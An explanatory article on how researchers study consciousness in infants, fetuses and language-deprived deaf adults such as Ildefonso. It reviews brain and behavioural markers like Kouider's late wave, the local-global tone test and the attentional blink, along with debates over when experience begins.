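# Consciousness before and without language: human infants, Ildefonso and other language-deprived adults

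## What is being asked, and why look at infants and at adults without language?

Consciousness is subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Nobody can observe another's experience directly, so adults learn about each other's experience largely through speech. People describe their headaches, their dreams and what they have just seen, and others generally believe them. Infants cannot give such descriptions, and neither can adults who never learned a language. Nobody has counted these adults, but most are deaf people who grew up among hearing people who do not sign. Philosophers, psychologists and linguists are interested in both groups because they seem to show what the human mind is like without words.

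Laboratory research on consciousness relies on speech as heavily as everyday life does. Lorina Naci, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, calls self-report "the gold standard proof" of subjective experience in Scientific American's *When does consciousness emerge in babies?*. In a typical experiment on adults, a researcher flashes a picture, covers it almost at once with a second picture, and asks whether the participant saw the first. The researcher then looks for brain activity that occurs only when people say they saw it. Such activity can serve as a marker of consciousness, meaning a behaviour or brain response that accompanies experience in adults and that researchers use as evidence of experience in those who cannot report it. Researchers trust the marker because it matches what adults report, but a baby can't give a report to check it against.

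Behaviour alone is a poorer guide to consciousness. People with blindsight, who have damage to the brain's primary visual cortex, deny seeing an object in front of them but can often point to it if an experimenter asks them to guess. Their brains use the light from the object, although as far as they can tell they have no experience of seeing it. A newborn fixes its eyes on faces, grimaces at a painful stimulus and reacts differently to its mother's voice than to a stranger's, but all of these responses could be automatic too.

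For adults without language the gap is narrower. They can point and mime, and they can answer a question if someone finds a way to ask it. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, worked with four deaf Nicaraguans who had never acquired a conventional language. The experimenter put two pictures back to back, so that each person faced one, and asked by gesture what the participant saw. All four answered correctly. Their answers were a report of sorts, and not much less than university students give in many vision experiments. Describing what a pain was like, or how last winter felt, would be far harder by gesture alone.

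The doubts about the two groups differ. Few people would question whether a healthy, awake adult feels a toothache just because he has no word for it, and the current disputes about him concern what he can think. People still dispute whether a newborn feels pain at all.

### Experience, self, thought, communication and language

A person who feels the sting of soap in their eyes is conscious in the sense above, whether or not they think anything about it. Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as a subject or as a distinct individual, as when a man sees his reflection in a shop window and wipes the crumbs off his chin. A being might be conscious without being self-conscious. From about 18 months, most toddlers who see themselves in a mirror with a dab of paint on their cheek will touch their own cheek, while younger children treat the reflection as a playmate. Failing this test is not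 evidence that a younger child can't feel the sting of soap.

Some of the disagreement about babies comes from people using the word "consciousness" in more than one sense. According to Scientific American, one camp of researchers reserves the word for beings that can reflect on themselves or make decisions, and so dates consciousness to early childhood. Another camp includes bare awareness of sensations and of the present moment, which could begin much earlier. The two camps can therefore agree about everything a baby does and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

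Thought, communication and language are different things. Someone who finds no keys in one coat and works out that they must be in the other has had a thought, possibly without any sentence running through their mind. Communication is getting something across by any means, such as pushing a plate away to show that one is full. Language is a shared system of words or signs with rules for combining them, and it lets a person say that yesterday's cancelled train will run tomorrow. Sign languages fully meet this definition, and the United Nations describes them as fully fledged natural languages, structurally distinct from spoken ones. A person who cannot speak may therefore know one or more languages, as deaf people who sign do.

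Linguists disagree about what counts as language. In *Homesign*, a review of research on deaf people without sustained access to a language, Goico and Horton (2023) describe two approaches. The older one looks for structure, in which sounds or handshapes combine into words, words into phrases, and phrases into sentences, with rules at each level. A newer generation of researchers doubts that languages are bounded objects, and studies how people make meaning with whatever they have, including gesture, objects and the surrounding scene. Who counts as having no language depends on the approach, because a person may fail a strict structural test and still, on the newer view, be making meaning throughout the day.

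### How a person grows up without a language

*Language acquisition for deaf children* (Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues, 2012) notes that children become fluent, without explicit teaching, in whatever accessible language surrounds them, and that a hearing child fails to acquire a language only in the most unusual circumstances. The famous examples are Victor of Aveyron, found in the French countryside around 1800, and Genie, whose family kept her in isolation in California until 1970. Both had suffered so much else that, as Goico and Horton point out, nobody could tell which of their difficulties came from the lack of language and which from the early trauma.

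The circumstances are ordinary for a deaf child. According to Gagne and Coppola, 5 to 10 per cent of deaf children have deaf parents who sign, and these children learn to sign as hearing children learn to speak. The other 90 to 95 per cent have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and only a small percentage of those parents become fluent. In *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health*, Hall, Smith and colleagues (2018) estimate that under 8 per cent of deaf children regularly take part in fluent two-way signing. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* reports that 5.8 per cent of hearing parents in the United States say they use American Sign Language (ASL). Both figures go back to survey work from 2009–10, so they do not independently confirm each other.

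Parents often have reasons for not signing. In the 1970s, American programmes that taught deaf children only speech discouraged signing, on the theory that it would interfere with talking. Humphries and colleagues describe health professionals who still advised families to keep a child with a cochlear implant (a device that stimulates the hearing nerve directly) away from sign language, and sometimes insisted on it. Implants help some children a great deal, but the results vary widely.

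Even so, most deaf children do not remain without a language for life. School usually gives them a second chance to learn one, because deaf pupils learn to sign from one another. But some miss this chance too. In Nicaragua, distance and poverty keep many deaf people away from special schools and from the signing community in the capital. In Iquitos, Peru, a policy of inclusion places deaf children in general schools. Goico and Horton report that a growing number pass through the system without sustained access to Peruvian Sign Language, so they still lack a language despite their schooling.

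Language deprivation is the general term for these situations. It means growing up without enough access to any language to learn one at the usual age. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* sets the critical window at roughly the first five years. Deprivation varies in degree, and an adult with no language is the most extreme case.

Nobody knows how many adults have no language. Coppola, in *Successful communication does not drive language development*, calls them "not rare but rarely studied" and cites a 2016 estimate by the World Federation of the Deaf that 70 per cent of deaf people lack access to language or education. She puts the figure for Nicaragua nearer 95 per cent. The federation gives a total of more than 70 million deaf people, over 80 per cent of them in developing countries, so the global estimate would come to some 49 million. That is not a count of languageless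 adults, because "language or education" covers both a woman who has never met a signer and one who signs fluently but never went to school, and the total presumably includes children.

Rich countries do not know how many adults have no language either. The United States census left out deafness for more than thirty years after 1930, and Mitchell (2016), in *Demographics for Deaf Education*, still ranks a one-off study from the early 1970s as the most comprehensive on the country's deaf population. Zuzunaga, Lee and Hlibok (2023), in *Data Equity for Deaf Communities*, cite more than 48 million Americans who are deaf or hard of hearing, but that figure includes people with slight loss in one ear and does not show who has a language. Mic's *The strange reason deaf children aren’t taught sign language* found no citable research even on how many deaf people are at risk of language deprivation.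 Naomi Caselli, a deaf studies researcher at Boston University, gave the outlet her guess that a majority are. But being at risk is very different from having no language at forty, so her guess does not tell us how many adults have none.

### Four kinds of people who are easy to confuse

A languageless adult has learned no spoken, signed or written language. The best-known example is Ildefonso, a deaf man who was in his twenties when the American interpreter Susan Schaller taught him to sign.

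A homesigner is a deaf person who, without access to a conventional language, has developed a gesture system, called homesign, with their family. Hearing relatives use homesign with the deaf person but speak to one another. The same person can therefore be described as both "languageless" and a "homesigner". Researchers disagree about how close homesign comes to being a language.

A late learner is someone who acquired a first language after the usual age. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* defines this as first systematic exposure after about age five to seven, though some deaf migrants reach the United States as adults with no language and start learning one there. Unlike people who still have no language, late learners can describe their earlier experience without it. However, they describe it from memory, using concepts they may have learned along with the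 signs.

By contrast, someone who has lost language, most often through a stroke, had words for decades, and those words may have helped to build abilities that survive the loss. If a former accountant with no usable language left can still do sums, then doing sums does not require language at the time. But this does not show whether anybody could have learned to do sums without language.

### What each group can and cannot show

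Infants lack both language and a mature brain. A six-month-old may fail a test because it lacks words, because its memory is still developing, or because it has poor control of its eyes and hands. Studying adults without language avoids this difficulty, since they have had decades to mature, but it raises others, because most have had little schooling and have only limited conversations, even at home.

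Deaf people call the last point "dinner table syndrome", which means sitting with a family that is talking and not knowing what anyone is saying. Hall and colleagues analysed a survey that asked 211 deaf adults in Rochester, New York, how often, as children, they had understood relatives talking to each other. Among those with hearing parents, 81 per cent chose an answer between "sometimes" and "never". Among those with at least one deaf parent, 19 per cent did, though that group had only about twenty people. The survey mostly reached people who sign, so somebody with no language has probably missed more. Direct conversation is also harder. Coppola reports an experiment in which four homesigners described simple events, such as a man pushing a chair. Deaf users of ASL understood the descriptions better than the homesigners' own mothers did.

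These adults take part in social life. Goico and Horton object to descriptions of them as isolated, and point to field studies in which deaf people without a conventional language build houses, play games and travel. The Nicaraguan homesigners whom Gagne and Coppola tested engaged readily with strangers and showed no sign of social impairment. But these adults have no partner who fully shares their way of communicating, and they miss everything that people learn by being told.

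The brain of an adult without language is also mature but not typical, so these adults differ from others in more than their lack of words. In people who learn a first language very late, the left hemisphere does not seem to become dominant for language, as it usually does, according to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* reports that deaf people with neither fluent speech nor early signing have less insulation on the nerve pathways that serve language.

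Researchers can deal with some of this by choosing whom to compare. Gagne and Coppola compared four homesigners, who averaged half a year of school, with two other groups of Nicaraguans. The first was eight hearing Spanish speakers who had about as little schooling but had heard a full language from birth. The second was six deaf adults who had gone to school for about ten years and had met other signers between the ages of two and five. They belonged to the first cohort of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf pupils in Managua began creating in the late 1970s. If the homesigners fail where the Spanish speakers succeed, lack of schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But with only four homesigners, one unusual person can shift the result.

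*Communicative deficits associated with maladaptive behavior in individuals with deafness* covers 61 deaf people in therapeutic communities who had almost no access to language before they started school at about six. The sample is large for this field but badly chosen for studying the effects of language deprivation. Nearly half had a moderate to severe intellectual disability and about a quarter had epilepsy, so their difficulties cannot be put down to language alone.

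In both groups, success is more informative than failure. One clear case of an infant or a languageless adult doing something shows that it doesn't require a conventional language, while a failure has several possible causes. Even success is limited evidence, because a hearing baby has been listening to speech since before birth and may recognise some words long before saying any, and a homesigner has homesign. The groups are most useful together because their handicaps differ. An ability that appears in both probably needs neither words nor schooling. If languageless adults have an ability that babies lack, growing up may be enough to develop it. Abilities that both groups lack but hearing adults with little schooling have are the hardest to interpret, but they are also the best candidates for something that language provides.

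### The two questions

One question is whether experience requires language. Some philosophers have argued that it does, or that it requires a kind of self-directed thought that only language users could have. If they are right, a newborn who grimaces feels no pain, and Ildefonso felt nothing until he learned to sign.

The other question is which kinds of thought need words, and it has no single answer. Keeping track of three objects, remembering last week, telling exactly nine things from ten and knowing that a friend is mistaken are different abilities, and language might matter to some and not others. A man who cannot count to ten can still have a toothache, and evidence about his counting has no bearing on whether it hurts. People often confuse the two questions and wrongly conclude from "he could not think about the future" that "there was nothing going on inside".

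## How can consciousness be detected in a baby who cannot report it?

Before researchers look for a marker of consciousness in babies, they need to know how reliable it is in adults. In the flashed-picture experiments, volunteers see the same picture on some trials and miss it on others, so any difference in brain activity probably has to do with seeing it. A promising marker should also disappear in people in a coma, under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep.

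Using an adult brain response to detect consciousness in babies requires two assumptions that nobody can check directly. The first is that the response accompanies the experience itself and not something adults do next, such as preparing an answer. The second is that the response means the same thing in a baby's brain, which is slower and still growing its connections. *EEG Dynamics in Children Before, During and After General Anesthesia* gives a reason to question the second assumption. The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As the anaesthetic took effect, the faster rhythms known as alpha and beta grew stronger in children older than six months but not in younger babies, although the drugs made both groups unconscious. Anyone who treated the older children's pattern as the sign of unconsciousness would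 have wrongly concluded that the younger babies were still awake.

Even for adults, clinicians have not yet accepted any marker of consciousness that works independently of a patient's behaviour, according to *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states*.

### Why looking and crying are weak evidence

*Markers of consciousness in infants* (Frohlich and Bayne, 2024) explains that the most convincing behavioural evidence of consciousness is deliberate action, which young babies don't have the motor control to produce. They can look at things and cry from their first day, which is proof enough for most parents, but these behaviours might be automatic.

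Most laboratory findings about newborns come from comparing their reactions to two stimuli. *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of hierarchical rule learning in newborns* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2020) argues that specialised areas of the cortex could compare the stimuli and trigger an automatic turn towards one of them. Such a turn would not establish that the baby is conscious. Crying after a heel prick doesn't establish it either, because it shows that the nervous system has detected harm (nociception), which can occur without felt pain.

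A lack of response is no more informative than a response. Some patients who seemed entirely unaware after a brain injury were in fact following instructions. When researchers asked them to imagine playing tennis, a scanner picked up the matching brain activity. Babies may also have experiences they cannot show, but this test doesn't work on them because they can't understand the instructions.

### A late response to a briefly shown face

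The best-known attempt to find an adult marker of consciousness in babies is a 2013 experiment by Sid Kouider and colleagues. They recorded EEG from 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months while showing them faces for a fraction of a second, masked by other images just before and after. The time each face stayed on screen ranged from far too short for a baby to see it to easily long enough.

In adults, sensory areas of the brain react to a picture within the first 200 to 300 milliseconds, whether or not the person sees it. A later response across the frontal and parietal lobes distinguishes seen pictures from unseen ones. Scientific American describes this response by its usual name, the P300. As the picture is shown for longer, the early activity grows gradually, while the late activity stays low until the picture becomes visible and then jumps.

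Kouider's team found a similar jump in all three age groups when the face was shown for about as long as they expected babies to need to see it. The jump was a long, slow wave that began about 750 milliseconds after the face appeared in the older babies. In the five-month-olds it was weaker and began at about 900 milliseconds. In a news report by Paul Gabrielsen, Kouider speculated that babies as young as two months might have it too.

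The wave may take three times as long to arrive in babies as in adults simply because babies' brains are slower, but nobody knew in advance when it should arrive, and infant studies have placed such waves anywhere from 680 to 1,200 milliseconds after the stimulus. Searching a wider range of times makes a chance finding more likely. The jump makes this less of a worry for Kouider's result, since random noise would be unlikely to jump at just the right duration. The masks may be another weak point. Many researchers think a mask hides a picture from adults by disrupting signals that loop back within the visual cortex. Those loops are immature in young babies, who might therefore see faces that the mask would hide from an adult.

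The meaning of the wave is harder to settle. Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains* reported that some researchers doubted it had anything to do with conscious experience. Kouider told Gabrielsen that consciousness is made up of working memory, the brain's brief store for what it is currently using. On that view, a wave that reflects holding a face in mind is the right thing to look for. Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, praised the study but said in The Scientist's *Visual Consciousness Emerges* that it suggested babies "have some sense of knowing that they see a face". If a baby can see a face without knowing that it sees it, the wave is a sign of something that requires more than experience.

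Researchers have the same disagreement about adults. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* describes two rival markers. The P3b, a part of the P300, fits global workspace theory, the view that information is conscious when it becomes available to many systems across the brain. The visual awareness negativity is a response at around 200 milliseconds in sensory regions at the back of the brain, and some researchers propose it as the marker of experience itself. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) polled people at two leading consciousness conferences, and the largest group placed the neural basis of infant consciousness in the sensory cortex. If that group is right, a newborn without a late wave could still have experiences.

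### A tone test for babies and fetuses

Another marker comes from the local-global test, a listening test that Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced in 2009 for patients with severe brain damage. The listener hears tones in groups of four. The last tone in each group either matches the first three or differs from them, which is the "local" pattern. Over several minutes, one kind of group is common and the other is rare, which is the "global" pattern.

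Suppose the usual group of tones is low-low-low-high. The brain reacts to the high tone because it differs from the tones just before it, but after many repetitions, a listener who has noticed the pattern also expects it. If researchers then play low-low-low-low, nothing changes within the group, so only a listener who remembers the usual group will be surprised. In a second run, low-low-low-low is the usual group and low-low-low-high is the rare one, which lets researchers separate the reaction to a change in tone from the reaction to a break in the pattern.

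| Usual group in this run | Group played | Last tone differs from the first three? | Breaks the run's pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| low-low-low-low | low-low-low-low | No | No |
| low-low-low-low | low-low-low-high | Yes | Yes |
| low-low-low-high | low-low-low-high | Yes | No |
| low-low-low-high | low-low-low-low | No | Yes |

An adult's brain reacts automatically to a changed tone, even in sleep or coma. Its late reaction to a rare group of tones disappears in those states, so researchers began using that reaction as a marker of consciousness.

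Basirat and colleagues (2014) adapted the tone test for three-month-olds, adding videos that matched the sounds to keep the babies awake and interested. The babies' brains reacted to both kinds of surprise, with a late slow wave much like the one in Kouider's experiment. This is the clearest infant result from the test.

The evidence from younger babies is weaker than summaries of it suggest. Moser and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. They recruited 33 babies and got usable recordings from 20, aged 13 to 59 days. Each run began with 30 repetitions of the usual group of tones, followed by 180 more groups, a quarter of them rare. The babies reacted clearly to a changed tone. But the researchers found no reaction to the rare groups between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last tone, the period they had planned to examine.

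Moser and colleagues then searched the whole recording from the 15 babies who had completed both runs, and found a difference between 720 and 745 milliseconds. It was strong in the five babies with the most variable heart rates, which is a sign of being awake or in active sleep, and absent in the five with the least variable. They called this search exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and asked for confirmation. Frohlich and Bayne nevertheless list the study among their key evidence as a response to rare groups in newborns, without mentioning that the planned test failed. The finding is a reasonable lead, but it is weak evidence because it rests on five babies and a 25-millisecond window.

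The team also tried the test on fetuses, in *Magnetoencephalographic signatures of conscious processing before birth* (Moser, Schleger and colleagues, 2021). Fifty-six pregnant women lay against the sensors while a sound balloon on the abdomen played the tones. The fetuses were between 25 and 40 weeks, and 43 of them gave usable data. Those of 35 weeks or more reacted differently to rare groups of tones, again mainly when they were active, but the younger ones did not.

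The 35-week boundary is less meaningful than it sounds. The researchers chose it to make two groups of similar size, and when they directly tested whether the effect differed between younger and older fetuses, they found no statistically significant difference. They presented the whole analysis as exploratory. The mothers could also hear the tones, and might have tensed a muscle at a surprising one despite being told to ignore them.

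Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz, a French paediatrician and neuroscientist who worked on both the three-month-old and the newborn studies, has a more basic doubt about the fetal study. As Frohlich and Bayne report it, the fetuses reacted to rare groups but not to a changed tone within a group. That is odd, because the changed tone is easier to detect and even comatose adults react to it. Perhaps the fetuses heard low-low-low-high as a single sound. Low-low-low-low would then be just a different sound, and noticing it would require only the automatic comparison that occurs in a sleeping adult.

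Even a perfect result would not settle what the test measures. You can hear every tone on a recording without noticing that the groups follow a pattern, so a listener might fail the test while having plenty of subjective experience. Adults fail it during REM sleep, when people often dream. Passing requires memory over several seconds, which Moser and colleagues treat as a basic form of consciousness, following the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who defined primary consciousness by the ability to learn from one's surroundings and adapt to them. Someone who means subjective experience by "consciousness" also needs the evidence from adults that links such experience to passing the test.

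### When attention blinks

People watching for two target pictures in a rapid stream often miss the second if it appears soon after the first, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. Dehaene (2026), a neuroscientist who helped develop global workspace theory, describes in his lectures a version in which adults look for a word in a stream of letter strings and then rate how visible it was, from not seen at all to fully seen. The ratings link the blink to what people say they experienced.

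The usual explanation is that the brain first processes both pictures without awareness, and then a slower, central stage takes them one at a time. While the first picture occupies that stage, the second cannot enter it. Hochmann and Kouider point out in *Acceleration of information processing en route to perceptual awareness in infancy* (2022) that the blink is attractive as a marker of consciousness because, in adults, it happens only if the person consciously saw the first picture.

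Hochmann and Kouider found an attentional blink in infants at five and eight months, and it got shorter with age. According to Frohlich and Bayne, a procedure that produces a 200-millisecond blink in adults and three-year-olds produces a 1,200-millisecond blink in five-month-olds. The length depends a good deal on the procedure, so the sixfold difference is more informative than either number. Hokkaido University's *Infants recognize rapid images, just like adults* (2021), for example, puts the adult blink at up to 500 milliseconds.

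Other laboratories have had mixed results. Tsurumi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional Blink in 7- to 8- Month-Old Infants*, showed babies a stream of images that changed every 100 milliseconds. The babies recognised two target faces when 800 milliseconds separated them but missed the second when the gap was 200 milliseconds, much as adults do. Lee, Tsurumi and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional blink in infants under 7 months*, tested five- and six-month-olds and found no attentional blink at either gap.

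The findings only appear to contradict each other. In Lee and colleagues' study, the younger babies failed to take in both faces whether the gap was 200 or 800 milliseconds, as would be expected if their attentional blink lasted 1,200 milliseconds and covered both gaps. A follow-up experiment also revealed a simpler problem. Babies under 180 days could not pick out even a single face at that speed, so the stream was too fast for the test to work at their age. Lee and colleagues attributed the failure to limited working memory.

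A newer experiment avoids the rapid stream. In *Dynamics of the attentional blink in preverbal infants*, Leroy, Naik and colleagues (2026) showed four-month-olds a teddy bear in the centre of the screen, then, 400, 800 or 1,200 milliseconds later, a face on one side and a scrambled face on the other. The babies missed the face at 400 milliseconds, noticed it at 800 only if it was on the left, and needed 1,200 to notice it on the right. This difference makes sense because the left side of the scene goes first to the right half of the brain, which usually leads in recognising faces.

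A baby might see a face but be slow to move its eyes, so Leroy and colleagues measured the babies' pupils and their brains' response to a flickering background as well as their gaze. At the longer gaps, when the face should have been visible, how deeply a baby had engaged with the teddy bear on a particular trial predicted whether it noticed the face, even though the pictures were the same every time. This resembles adult experiments in which the same picture is sometimes seen and sometimes missed.

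Leroy and colleagues take their results as support for a slower global workspace in early infancy. A critic could accept the bottleneck and still question whether it limits experience. Perhaps the babies saw the second face dimly but had no room to remember it or act on it. Adults say they did not see the second picture, which counts somewhat against this possibility, but their reports also depend on memory.

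Other kinds of attention are less useful as markers. When something bright or sudden grabs a three-month-old's attention, the frontal and parietal networks become active, as they do in adults. But Frohlich and Bayne note that people with blindsight can have their attention drawn by objects they deny seeing, so attention captured by a stimulus may not require awareness. Attention under the baby's own control is more persuasive evidence. By about four months, babies can learn to stop themselves glancing at a flash on one side when an attractive display is about to appear on the other.

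Infants are slow to process what they see outside the blink too. In *Slow vision as a developmental feature*, Hochmann, Spriet and Papeo (2026) studied 160 infants and found that babies of four and nine months needed far longer than adults to sort objects into categories. Trinity College Dublin's *New research sheds fresh light on mystery of infant consciousness* suggests that if babies are conscious, they may take in fewer things at a time and need longer to grasp each one.

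### Lips, voices and networks at rest

When people hear the syllable "ba" while watching a video of a mouth saying "ga", they often perceive "da", because the brain combines the sound and the sight. This is called the McGurk effect. In adults it disappears when a technique called flash suppression keeps the moving lips out of awareness, which suggests that people must consciously see the mouth for the brain to combine the two.

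Denis Burnham and Barbara Dodd (2004) tested babies between four and five months old. One group heard "ba" while watching a person mouth "ga" until they lost interest, and then heard syllables with no lip movements. They treated "da" as familiar, although nobody had played it to them, and "ba" as new, although it was the sound that had been playing. Babies who had watched a matching "ba" did not react this way. According to Frohlich and Bayne, the effect is consistent from five months and less consistent at four.

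The experiment is clever, but the adult evidence is its weakest part. The brain can combine some sights and sounds without awareness. According to a review that Frohlich and Bayne cite, consciousness is more likely to be necessary the more complex or novel the stimuli are. A talking mouth is complex, and fairly novel to a baby, which helps the argument. But flash suppression also weakens the visual signal from the lips, and the adult effect may disappear because too little of that signal gets through. In that case, the baby result would be little evidence of experience.

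*Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states* describes a newer brain measure of how adults combine touch and sound in the space close to their bodies. This integration is present when people are awake or dreaming and absent in dreamless sleep, so measuring it seems to detect the experience in dreams that the tone test misses. In 72 patients with disorders of consciousness, the measure correlated with behavioural signs of awareness and predicted recovery. Patients do not have to perform any task, so a version for babies is conceivable.

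Researchers can study brain networks without giving the baby any stimulus. They put the baby in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow, and see which regions become more and less active together. In adults, the default mode network is active during daydreaming and thoughts about oneself, while the dorsal attention network is active when someone attends to the outside world. The two networks influence each other, and in adults this interaction returns as people recover consciousness after anaesthesia or serious brain damage. Hu and colleagues (2022) found signs of the same interaction in nearly 300 newborns. They also scanned 73 premature babies once the babies had reached their due dates.

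The sample is very large for the field, which matters because earlier studies disagreed. One found no default mode network in infants, another found a "primitive and incomplete" one at two weeks, and a third reported that the main hubs of the infant brain were almost all in sensory and motor areas. The results from Hu and colleagues make it hard to argue that the relevant wiring is missing at birth.

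The presence of these brain networks does not establish that a newborn is conscious. Researchers usually scan newborns while they sleep, so the networks can appear when a baby may be experiencing nothing. Frohlich and Bayne acknowledge that consciousness can also occur without default mode activity. *Infant Consciousness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes only that the networks suggest "a developing capacity for conscious processing".

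### Putting weak markers together

None of these results is decisive on its own. In *Consciousness in the cradle* (2023), Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues therefore proposed a "cluster approach", in which researchers check whether many different markers appear at about the same age instead of looking for one decisive marker. Any one marker might be misleading for reasons specific to it, but a brain wave, an illusion and a lapse of attention are unlikely to all be misleading at once. Researchers also don't have to choose a theory of consciousness before using this approach.

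According to Frohlich and Bayne, the presence of a marker is evidence of consciousness only if the marker is specific, meaning that it rarely appears without consciousness, and its absence is evidence against consciousness only if the marker is sensitive, meaning that conscious beings rarely lack it. Speech is specific but not sensitive, since many conscious people cannot speak, so a baby's lack of speech is not evidence that the baby lacks consciousness. From the markers they review, they judge that babies are probably conscious by five months, if not earlier.

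A cluster of markers provides stronger evidence when the markers are more independent of one another. Suppose each of three markers is three times as likely to appear in a conscious being as in an unconscious one. If they are independent, finding all three multiplies the odds of consciousness by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If they all reflect the same late stage of processing, the odds rise by little more than a factor of three. Kouider's late wave, the reaction to rare groups of tones and the attentional blink are all closely connected with global workspace theory, although Frohlich and Bayne say that their collection of markers does not lean towards any theory. The McGurk effect and the resting networks are more independent, but less closely linked to consciousness in adults.

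The timing may also have more ordinary explanations. Nerve fibres throughout a baby's brain gain insulation during these months and carry signals faster, so many abilities might improve together, whether or not they involve experience. The age at which markers appear also depends on which babies researchers have managed to test. Dehaene-Lambertz, in *Perceptual awareness in human infants*, considers the evidence good for the second half of the first year and less solid before five months, mainly because there are few studies.

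In *Cluster Kinds and the Developmental Origins of Consciousness* (2024), Henry Taylor and Andrew Bremner like the approach but point out that Bayne and colleagues chose markers that fit an early start. Other markers, including verbal report, appear late, and it is unclear what to conclude if one cluster forms in the first months and another much later. Bremner told Medical Xpress (2024) that researchers should collect both sorts of markers and consider several patterns of development, including two separate clusters and a gradual emergence from pregnancy through early childhood.

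Frohlich and Bayne's rule about sensitivity deals adequately with verbal report. It would not deal with a late marker that conscious adults almost always have, so the warning in the reply against leaving such markers out is fair. However, the two clusters of markers need not imply competing dates for the start of consciousness. The early cluster might go with having experiences and the late one with being able to reflect on them.

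### A beep in place of a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index, one of the most accurate markers of consciousness in adults, is missing from the cluster because researchers cannot ethically use it on babies. To measure it, they send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, record the brain's response, and calculate how much the recording can be compressed, much as a computer compresses a file. A response that stays in one place or is the same everywhere shrinks to very little, while one that spreads widely and differs from region to region shrinks less.

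The index is based on the idea that conscious brain activity has to be both integrated and differentiated, as *Evaluating Complexity of Fetal MEG Signals* explains. Brain regions must influence each other without all doing the same thing. In adults, the index separates waking from dreamless sleep and anaesthesia very well, and the person does not need to understand, attend or respond.

Magnetic stimulation is unsuitable for very young brains. Frohlich, Bayne and colleagues therefore proposed, in *Not with a “zap” but with a “beep”* (2023), using a sound or another sensory stimulus instead and measuring the complexity of the response in the same way. Frohlich and Bayne suggest that a smell might work too. Patients with brain injuries sometimes sniff differently depending on the odour, which is a sign of consciousness, and newborns already prefer the smell of their mother's breast. One test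 could record both the sniff and the brain's response to the odour.

A beep is an imperfect substitute for a pulse because it reaches the cortex only through the ear and the auditory pathways. A weak response might come from poor hearing or from a sleeping brain that blocks out sounds. By late 2024, researchers had begun work on the test but had not yet carried it out properly in newborns using recordings from many points on the head.

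Early evidence from related measurements is mixed. Spontaneous brain activity becomes more complex around birth, and it is more complex in active sleep than in quiet sleep, which would fit a gradual emergence of consciousness. But the fetal brain's response to sounds becomes less complex as pregnancy progresses, especially in males. Those fetal recordings reduced each response to a single signal, so they could not show how activity differed between brain regions, which the index requires.

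## When does consciousness begin, and do newborns feel pain?

Proposed dates for the start of consciousness range from the middle of pregnancy to after the first birthday. The people who propose them mostly agree about how the brain develops but disagree about which part of that development produces experience. Doctors count pregnancy from the mother's last period, so a full-term baby arrives at about 40 weeks and the second trimester ends at about 28.

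### Before 24 weeks: the brainstem

The earliest dates come from people who think consciousness depends on the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) argue in *When does consciousness arise?* that the most basic experiences are feelings such as hunger, pain and cold, and that two brainstem systems produce them. The ascending reticular activating system keeps the rest of the brain awake. The periaqueductal gray, a column of cells in the midbrain, makes the waking state feel good or bad.

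Both systems form early. The first cells of the arousal system appear at six to eight weeks, and by 19 weeks the periaqueductal gray has receptors for several of the brain's signalling chemicals, including opioids. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, takes far longer to mature.

Damage to the arousal system causes coma. Extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray removes nearly every behavioural sign of consciousness in several mammals, and in a few recorded human cases. These findings establish that consciousness needs the brainstem, but not that the brainstem can produce it alone. The evidence that the brainstem might be enough comes mainly from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cerebral hemispheres. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite reports that these children prefer certain music, respond to pain and tell familiar people from strangers. These reports count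 against the view that experience requires a cortex, but the evidence is behavioural, and a sceptic can doubt that it shows experience for the same reasons they might doubt that a newborn's grimace does.

Despite this anatomy, Sal-Sarria and colleagues think a fetus most likely begins to feel in the third trimester, and they do not claim that it feels anything at 19 weeks. They consider the evidence weak at 15 weeks and still too thin for a strong claim between 23 and 28 weeks.

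Frohlich and Bayne do not think consciousness could feasibly begin in the second trimester. When doctors give young infants spinal anaesthesia, which blocks signals from the body, the infants enter a sleep-like state with slow brain waves. A young brain therefore seems to need incoming signals to stay conscious, and for most of the second trimester those signals can't reach the cortex. However, spinal anaesthesia also cuts off signals to the brainstem, so it is unclear whether consciousness depends on signals reaching the cortex or the brainstem.

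### After about 24 weeks: the thalamus and the cortex

Most neuroscientists who give a date before birth base it on when the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals from the senses to the cortex, connects to the cortex. In *The Emergence of Human Consciousness*, Lagercrantz and Changeux (2009) write that nerve fibres start growing out of the thalamus at about 12 to 16 weeks but stop in a temporary layer beneath the cortex. After about 24 weeks they grow into the cortex itself, and the pathways that carry pain signals become functional at around 29 or 30 weeks.

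*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* (Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni, 2025) dates these connections to around week 25, and other estimates differ by a week or so. If consciousness requires the cortex, it cannot begin before these connections form, though it may begin later. The review *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development* concluded on anatomical grounds that consciousness before 24 weeks is rather unlikely, but it found only eight papers on how consciousness begins in the fetus and the premature newborn.

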